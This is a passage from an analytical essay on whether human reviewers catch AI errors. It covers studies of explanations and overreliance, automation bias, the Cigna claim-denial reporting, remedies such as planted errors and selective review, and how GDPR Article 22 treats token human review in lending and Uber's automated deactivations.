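Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed to help in earlier experiments because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check the model's reasoning might as well answer the question unaided or just accept the output. On this view, people choose to over-rely on the model, and they do so less often when checking is easy or when a correct answer is worth more to them.

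To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested route drawn on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the line had no clear effect on overreliance. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that people also chose the right exit more often. DARPA's finding that explanations helped only on sufficiently hard tasks fits this account.

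The format mattered as much as the content. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than when they saw the line, and about as many as when they had no explanation. In another version, the researchers turned the line blue after the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit, but the group is too small to show much more than that people reject an answer they can see is wrong.

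As the researchers expected, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If a model is wrong one time in four, checking every maze gains a participant at most 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower, so accepting every answer can be reasonable when the bonus is small.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends this to the general claim that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the answer. It compares the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. In another of its examples, a model is asked where Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if a model calls a film review positive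 and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a lending task, they did not do better together, and in the remaining three they did better even without explanations. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known. The maze studies are better evidence in this respect, because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions beforehand.

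If Fok and Weld are right, premise 2 depends less on premise 1 than it seems to. An explanation can help a reviewer check an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached that answer, and a faithful explanation can be useless for checking. Faithfulness still matters to an auditor, who wants to know how the model will treat future applicants.

Their account also distinguishes wrong inputs from wrong predictions in lending. Suppose the explanation gives low income as the main reason for a refusal. The officer can check the recorded income against the applicant's payslip and find a typing error. But if the income is correct and the model wrongly predicted that she would default, no document in the file can show that she would have repaid. Explanations should therefore help officers catch wrong inputs more than wrong predictions, and a bank that wants to use them for this should put the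 source document beside each reason.

### Information that reviewers do not use

Overreliance is usually defined as following a model's recommendation when it is wrong. Fok and Weld illustrate a weakness in this definition with two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the usual definition the loan officer was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, although he could not have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether he follows the model when it is more likely than he is to be right.

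Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, imagine a perfectly rational decider who sees the case, the reviewer's initial answer and the model's answer. She knows how often the reviewer and the model are each right in cases of that kind, and always follows the one more likely to be right. Her average score is the rational benchmark, $R$. The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is what she would score if she had to pick either the model or the reviewer and follow that choice in every case.

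The reviewer in the invented example got 82 of 100 cases right. Suppose that his own first answer differs from the model's in 30 of them:

| Cases | Number | Model right | Reviewer's first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| They differ, and the file is routine | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| They differ, and the file has a document the model did not read | 10 | 2 | 8 |

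The baseline, always following the model, gives 80 correct decisions. The rational decider follows the model on the 20 routine files and the reviewer on the other 10, which gives 62 + 16 + 8 = 86, six more than the baseline. The reviewer makes 82 correct decisions, which is two of those six.

Guo and colleagues divide what he loses into two parts. They define his reliance level as the share of disagreements in which he follows the model, and $R^m$ as the best score anyone could get with that same reliance level. If $B$ is his actual score, then

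$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

He overrules the model in 10 of the 30 disagreements and follows it in 20, as often as the rational decider does, so his reliance loss is zero. But he follows it in the wrong cases, so his discrimination loss is 4/6, or 67%. By the usual measure he accepts 70% of the model's wrong outputs, and his manager might conclude that he should trust it less. Trusting it less would not help unless he also learned to pay attention to the document the model did not read.

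Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed Bansal's data on law school questions. People followed the model somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The benchmark in the main analysis may be too high, because they fitted the ideal decisions to the same data used to score them, but a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

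They also point out that their rational decider would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is computed from the case and the model's output, and she already has both. A real loan officer might still gain from one, since he doesn't know how reliable the model is on each kind of file and may overlook something important. But that suggests giving him information that LIME and SHAP don't provide. Guo and colleagues recommend showing people how the model's answers relate to the truth, such as how often it has been right in similar cases. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who were told the model's overall accuracy distinguished its good answers from its bad ones better than people who saw a heat map of the text.

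### Explanations written by language models

Experiments published in 2026 give little sign so far that reviewers catch more errors with explanations in fluent prose than with highlighted words, even though people can read prose without training.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations, including a version written to be very persuasive. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong and the explanation supported a wrong answer. People distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw no explanation, and explanations hardly changed their overall accuracy. The analysis separating right from wrong predictions was exploratory, but its result matches what Bansal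 and colleagues found with highlighted words five years earlier. People also took much longer to answer when they saw the most persuasive explanations, so the extra reliance was not simply a result of rushing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a more favourable result for AI advice drawn from several types of data. Adding plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. It rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of data.

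According to the paper, however, this result does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between the two. Higher acceptance alone can produce a gain of this size. In the example with 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, raising the acceptance rate for both by three percentage points adds 2.4 correct decisions and removes 0.6, a net gain of 1.8, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting errors.

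Explanations can also fail to correct underreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they answered 48.8% correctly, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their confidence rose during the experiment, but explanations did not improve their accuracy. The study had about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

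A language model may still be able to write a useful explanation. In two of the five successful tasks in Fok and Weld's table, people could interact with the AI instead of reading a fixed explanation. The officer can check an explanation that quotes the line in a bank statement where a payment failed, but a well-written paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile" only gives him a reason to agree with the model.

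### Doctors compared with crowd workers

Most of these participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Professionals know their subject and have more to lose from a mistake, so we might expect them to use explanations better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest test described here, was a randomised trial with hospital clinicians.

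The Hospitalist reports that the trial included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For the cases with AI advice, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

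Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher with an ordinary model and explanations than with no AI. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it does not show that explanations helped. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), accuracy fell by 11.3% with a biased model, and explanations did not restore it.

The explanations for the biased models clearly exposed their flaws. The university's own account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes images showing that the model relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation can be useful when it exposes an obvious flaw of this kind, but in this trial clinicians' accuracy still did not recover. The clinicians may not have understood what the highlighted areas meant, or may have assumed that the model had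 detected something they had missed.

Smaller medical studies mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

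*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested how AI predictions affected people diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. With or without explanations, correct predictions helped them, and wrong ones either had no significant effect or misled them. Explanations seemed to make people more confident when the AI was right and less confident when it was wrong, as premise 2 requires, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

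*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves their accuracy, and nobody can rely on it too much.

The medical results therefore give little reason to think that the failures are limited to crowd workers. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference. Even so, doctors may act differently when treating a patient than when reading a description of one, and results for doctors may not apply to loan officers.

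In one respect, the experiments may overestimate how well reviewers at a bank would catch errors. Bansal's participants on the review tasks learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could discover where the model tended to fail. A loan officer gets no such feedback on the refusals he confirms. But he may be able to check the model by phoning the applicant and asking for a missing document, which people reading beer reviews could not do.

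## Limits of attention, time and understanding in reviewers

A loan officer can phone an applicant only if he has ten minutes to spare. Suppose the bank gives him 400 files in an eight-hour day. Even if he takes no breaks, he has

$$\frac{8\times 3600}{400}=72\text{ seconds}$$

for each file. If 2% of the model's outputs are wrong, 8 of the 400 files contain a mistake. Premise 3 is that reviewers have the attention, the time and the authority to use an explanation. He needs all three to find those 8 files, however good the explanations are.

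Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. On an average day he will want to look into about 25 files, fewer than 6 of which will contain a mistake. Spending ten minutes on each of the 25 takes more than four hours and leaves about 36 seconds for each remaining file. Because most of his suspicions will turn out to be wrong, he also has a reason to act on fewer of them.

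### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in pictures made to resemble X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals have the same difficulty. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast clinic over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the clinic read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

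In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a change in people's willingness to report a target, rather than their ability to see one. Someone who has found almost nothing all day needs stronger evidence before reporting a target, so he also raises fewer false alarms. Loan files differ from photographs, so nobody should apply these percentages directly to lending. But an officer who finds 98% of refusals sound could easily start to need more evidence before doubting one.

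### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes two kinds of error that result. A loan officer makes an error of omission if he overlooks a mistyped income because the system did not flag it. He makes an error of commission if he confirms the system's refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it.

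In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

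According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A small trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2025 suggests that this still holds for language models. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors given sound advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given advice with errors planted in half the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

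The review also found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. In a 1993 flight simulation study by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people had to steer, manage fuel and watch an automatic monitoring system for failures. They missed many more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They detected failures well when watching the system was their only task. A bank could therefore get better reviews from the same officer by reducing his other work.

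This evidence and the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check when checking is worth the effort can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Telling someone to be careful does not make checking quicker or more rewarding. An officer with 72 seconds per file may know about automation bias and still have no time to look for the payslip.

### The feeling of understanding

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot keep the relevant facts in mind at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this limit in 2005 by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five variables they did no better than guessing.

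Income and arrears interact in this way in our loan case, but two features have only one possible interaction. Four features have 11, counting every group of two or more, and 12 features have 4,083. A SHAP list is easy to read because it leaves these interactions out, whereas SCHUFA's 12 factors are manageable because they have no interactions to remember.

People also tend to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips and locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. The illusion was much weaker for facts and procedures, where people can tell more easily whether they know the answer.

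The basic effect has held up well. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated a well-known study of political opinions in 2021, people again felt that they understood a policy less after trying to explain it. But contrary to the original study's claim, the attempt did not make their opinions more moderate.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who were given explanations of an AI model. They showed SHAP explanations of single predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them technical specialists, and let them work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. A loan officer who has read a hundred SHAP lists may likewise think he knows the model better than he does. His manager could check by changing the income in a file and asking him to predict the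 new score.

An explanation may raise trust even when it contains no information. Langer's photocopier experiment offers some support for this, but its result is weaker than its fame suggests. The effect of giving an empty reason came from a comparison of two groups of only 15 people each, and in a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people paid attention to the reason even when the favour was small.

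In a study published in 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave users of a meal recommendation program no explanation, a real explanation or an explanation that conveyed nothing. People reported similar levels of trust after the empty explanation and the real one. But the study had only 30 participants across the three groups, so it could have missed a sizeable difference, and it measured trust rather than mistakes. The result is still a reason to test whether a bank's explanations do more than an empty one such as "we calculated this score from the information in your file".

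### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. At that speed our loan officer would finish his 400 files in eight minutes. At 72 seconds each, 300,000 claims would keep about 19 doctors busy full time for the two months.

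Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. Former employees told ProPublica that when the diagnosis was not on the list, doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

The PxDx case involves no black box in the technical sense. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Anyone could understand a rule that pays for a test with some diagnoses and not others, so Rudin's interpretable models would not have prevented the problem the former employees describe, which came from what the doctors didn't read.

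One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read the records and decided in his favour, seven months after the test.

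Review with the patient's file open eventually worked, but few patients get that far. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If people appealed mistaken refusals at that rate, the other 95% would stand.

The shortage of time was also partly a business decision. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that developed the system, told the reporters that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, and one director had refused 121,000 claims in two months. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

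Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal, and that PxDx sped up payment of valid claims. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved. Their figures are evidence of how quickly claims were reviewed, but do not show how many refusals were wrong.

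Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) go forward. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so how long the doctors spent is still in dispute.

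### Overseers who received discriminatory advice

Reviewers with more time may still fail to act on the problem they are supposed to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

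Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from a fair system or a discriminatory one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice came from the discriminatory system. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had some influence.

The people who rejected 45% of recommendations were using their own judgement rather than rubber-stamping, but their judgement did not correct the bias. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are discriminatory and the other 80 are fair, and a reviewer overturns 45% of each group. He stops 9 discriminatory recommendations but also overturns 36 fair ones. Urging him to trust the system less would make him overturn more of both.

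In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. This bears on the authority that premise 3 requires, because an officer may be allowed to overturn a refusal and still not know whether the bank wants him to do so for reasons of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, which is plausible given the influence of participants' own prejudices.

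Oversight does sometimes work. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of them. They also had information from the caller and from county records. A loan officer who sees only the score and its explanation has no such independent information to check the score against.

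Practice alone does not seem to provide the same protection. In The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it for several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked. The researchers want the law to require tests of whether human oversight works, which seems reasonable given how much the results vary.

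### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy is to make reviewers think before the AI's answer can influence them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did.

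These designs also had drawbacks. People least liked the ones that helped them most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people also followed the AI less often when it was right, so an increase in underreliance offset part of the reduction in overreliance.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Surprisingly, they took no longer to complete the task.

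Loans might be different, because the officer would have to read a file he could otherwise skim. If an unaided decision takes him three minutes, he can handle 160 files a day, and the bank needs two and a half officers instead of one.

A less time-consuming version shows reviewers the AI's assessment only when it differs from their own. Nora Eisemann and colleagues described one in a 2025 study of 463,094 women in Germany's breast screening programme. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared 3,959 times, for only 1.5% of the women whose radiologists used the software, and doctors eventually diagnosed cancer in 204 of these cases.

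The study was not randomised, and a second radiologist read every image, so some of the 204 cancers might have been found anyway. The software also labelled many images as normal in advance, so radiologists sometimes started with its opinion. Even so, the alerts prompted them to re-examine a small number of images, of which about one in 19 showed cancer. The equivalent for a bank would be to hide the model's score until the officer has decided, then reopen only the files where the decision and the score conflict.

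### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller argued in 2023 that decision aids should often give no recommendation. The reviewer would propose possible answers, and the system would supply evidence for and against each one. If the loan officer thinks the applicant will repay, the system might list her new employment contract in favour and her arrears against. He would have to weigh them himself, because the system would not show him a figure such as 0.20 to agree with.

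Miller's paper proposed an approach without testing it, but Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version in 2024. People who received evidence for and against each answer decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but slightly more often failed to use it when it was right. Bansal and colleagues had a worse result when they highlighted evidence for both answers, perhaps because their system also gave a recommendation.

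The officer still depends on the system to choose the evidence, so premise 1 holds. A list that omits the colleague's remark in the margin is misleading even if it is neutral.

A system can instead keep the recommendation and explain where the reviewer is likely to disagree with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 628 people. Their system predicted the answer a person would probably give and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. Compared with ordinary explanations, this improved people's later decisions without the AI and did not make their assisted decisions less accurate. Reviewers who keep their skill are more likely to notice when a model makes a mistake, but the experiment did not follow anyone through months of routine work.

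### Planting test errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, the bank can make them less rare. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In our example, 8 of 400 files contain a wrong output. To raise the share from 2% to about 10%, the bank would have to add 36 files with planted mistakes:

$$\frac{8+36}{400+36}\approx 0.10$$

The files with planted errors take up 43 minutes of the officer's day, at 72 seconds each. If the results for luggage pictures held for loan files, he might miss 16% of the real errors instead of closer to 30%, and so catch about one more per day. He would also raise more false alarms, because the planted errors would make him more likely to doubt any file. The bank must then make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real applicant.

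Short training sessions may achieve much of this for less. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people brief periods in which targets were common and told them after each picture whether they were right. The participants then stayed more alert when targets became rare again. The sessions would also give the loan officer feedback, which he never gets on the refusals he confirms.

Research on automated control rooms and cockpits also supports handing the task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation. The bank could give the officer a few unscored files each day. That would keep him in practice, whereas planted errors prepare him only for the kinds of mistake the bank has thought of.

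### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The bank could instead save the officer's time for files on which the model is least certain. Suppose it sends him 80 of the 400 and lets the rest go through. The catch rates below are invented, on the assumption that he finds more errors when he has longer to look:

| | All 400 files | 80 files with 6 of the errors | 80 files with 4 of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
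| Time per file | 72 seconds | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of these errors he catches | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Errors that get through, out of 8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Selective review does about as well as checking everything if the 80 files contain six of the eight errors, and much worse if they contain four. The result depends on whether the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Selective review may miss a typing error, because a model given an income of £3,000 instead of £30,000 will refuse the loan with high confidence.

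The best evidence for using software to direct reviewers' attention comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10 and one read the others, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every image. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that the software arrangement cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. Results published in January 2026 covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which a radiologist could have missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that saving time had not made screening worse.

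The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the benefit did not come from the sorting alone. At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The researchers could also count the cancers that screening had missed, because the women affected later fell ill. A bank has no such record of its mistaken refusals. So if it stops reviewing refusals that the model makes with high confidence, it should still send the officer a random sample of them and lend to some of those applicants.

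## What the law counts as human review

If a bank's loan officer reviews only the doubtful files and a random sample of the rest, the bank can reject other applicants using its model alone, without human review. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR limits when a bank may do this.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still decide this way in three situations:

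- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This intervention is a safeguard for a decision that the model has already made. An officer who takes part before the refusal can keep the decision outside Article 22.

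This gives the bank a reason to employ a token reviewer:

| What happens to her application | Solely automated, read literally? | What Article 22 gives her |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses her and nobody looks | Yes | The bank needs one of the three exceptions, and she can usually ask for a person to look again |
| The officer studies her file and can change the result | No | Nothing |
| The officer presses "confirm" because 0.20 is less than 0.50 | No | Nothing |

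On a literal reading of Article 22, the applicant in the last row is worst off, because nobody has considered her file and she has no right to ask for a person to consider it.

European regulators reject that reading in joint guidelines, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) quotes in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The officer who only compares 0.20 with 0.50 fails that test. But the word "meaningful" comes from the guidelines, not Article 22, and guidelines do not bind a court.

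### When the score is the decision

It is harder to identify the decision-maker when one company calculates the credit score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

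The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the loan applicant the additional information that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender might owe it to her but could not provide it, because SCHUFA had never told the lender how it calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The argument over SCHUFA was about whether a score is a "decision". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 could cover a refusal of credit.

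The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that an insufficient score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the involvement of bank staff made no difference, since they nearly always followed the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the article's three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision that might have supplied one.

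Our bank calculates its own score, so there is no second company to hold responsible. The reasoning still matters to the bank because a regulator could argue that an officer who follows the score in almost every case adds nothing to the decision.

How often the officer follows the score is a poor measure of how carefully he reviews it, though. Suppose the model is wrong in 8 of 400 files. A perfect reviewer would follow it in the other 392, or 98% of the time, and an officer who never opened a file would follow it in all 400. The test works well enough for a credit bureau, where the aim is to get information from the company that has it, but it can't be used to tell a careful officer with an accurate model from a careless officer.

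The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and add effective oversight. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS presents the recommendation as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

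### Uber's automatic deactivations

Most of these difficulties do not arise in the largest Article 22 case so far, because the Dutch authority found that nobody had looked at the decisions.

The case began when 171 French Uber drivers took their complaints to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The organisation complained on their behalf to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator led the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022.

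Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Grounds for suspicion included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

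The Dutch authority concluded that these decisions were fully automated and had serious consequences, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts this at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches.

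Uber rejects the finding. The company told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and other years, so it does not show how many drivers lost income.

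Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's appeal was still pending at that time. The outcome is uncertain, since close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge, according to PPC Land.

If the courts agree that no person was involved, they will not have to decide how much involvement is enough. A bank whose officer spends 72 seconds on each file would learn more if the courts examined the reviews Uber says it carried out. Lawyers writing on Mondaq report the Dutch authority's view that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome.

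### Guidance on meaningful review

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirms that a decision with meaningful intervention falls outside Article 22. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. Reviewers should consider relevant factors that the algorithm leaves out, and should have a manageable workload and real authority to override it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

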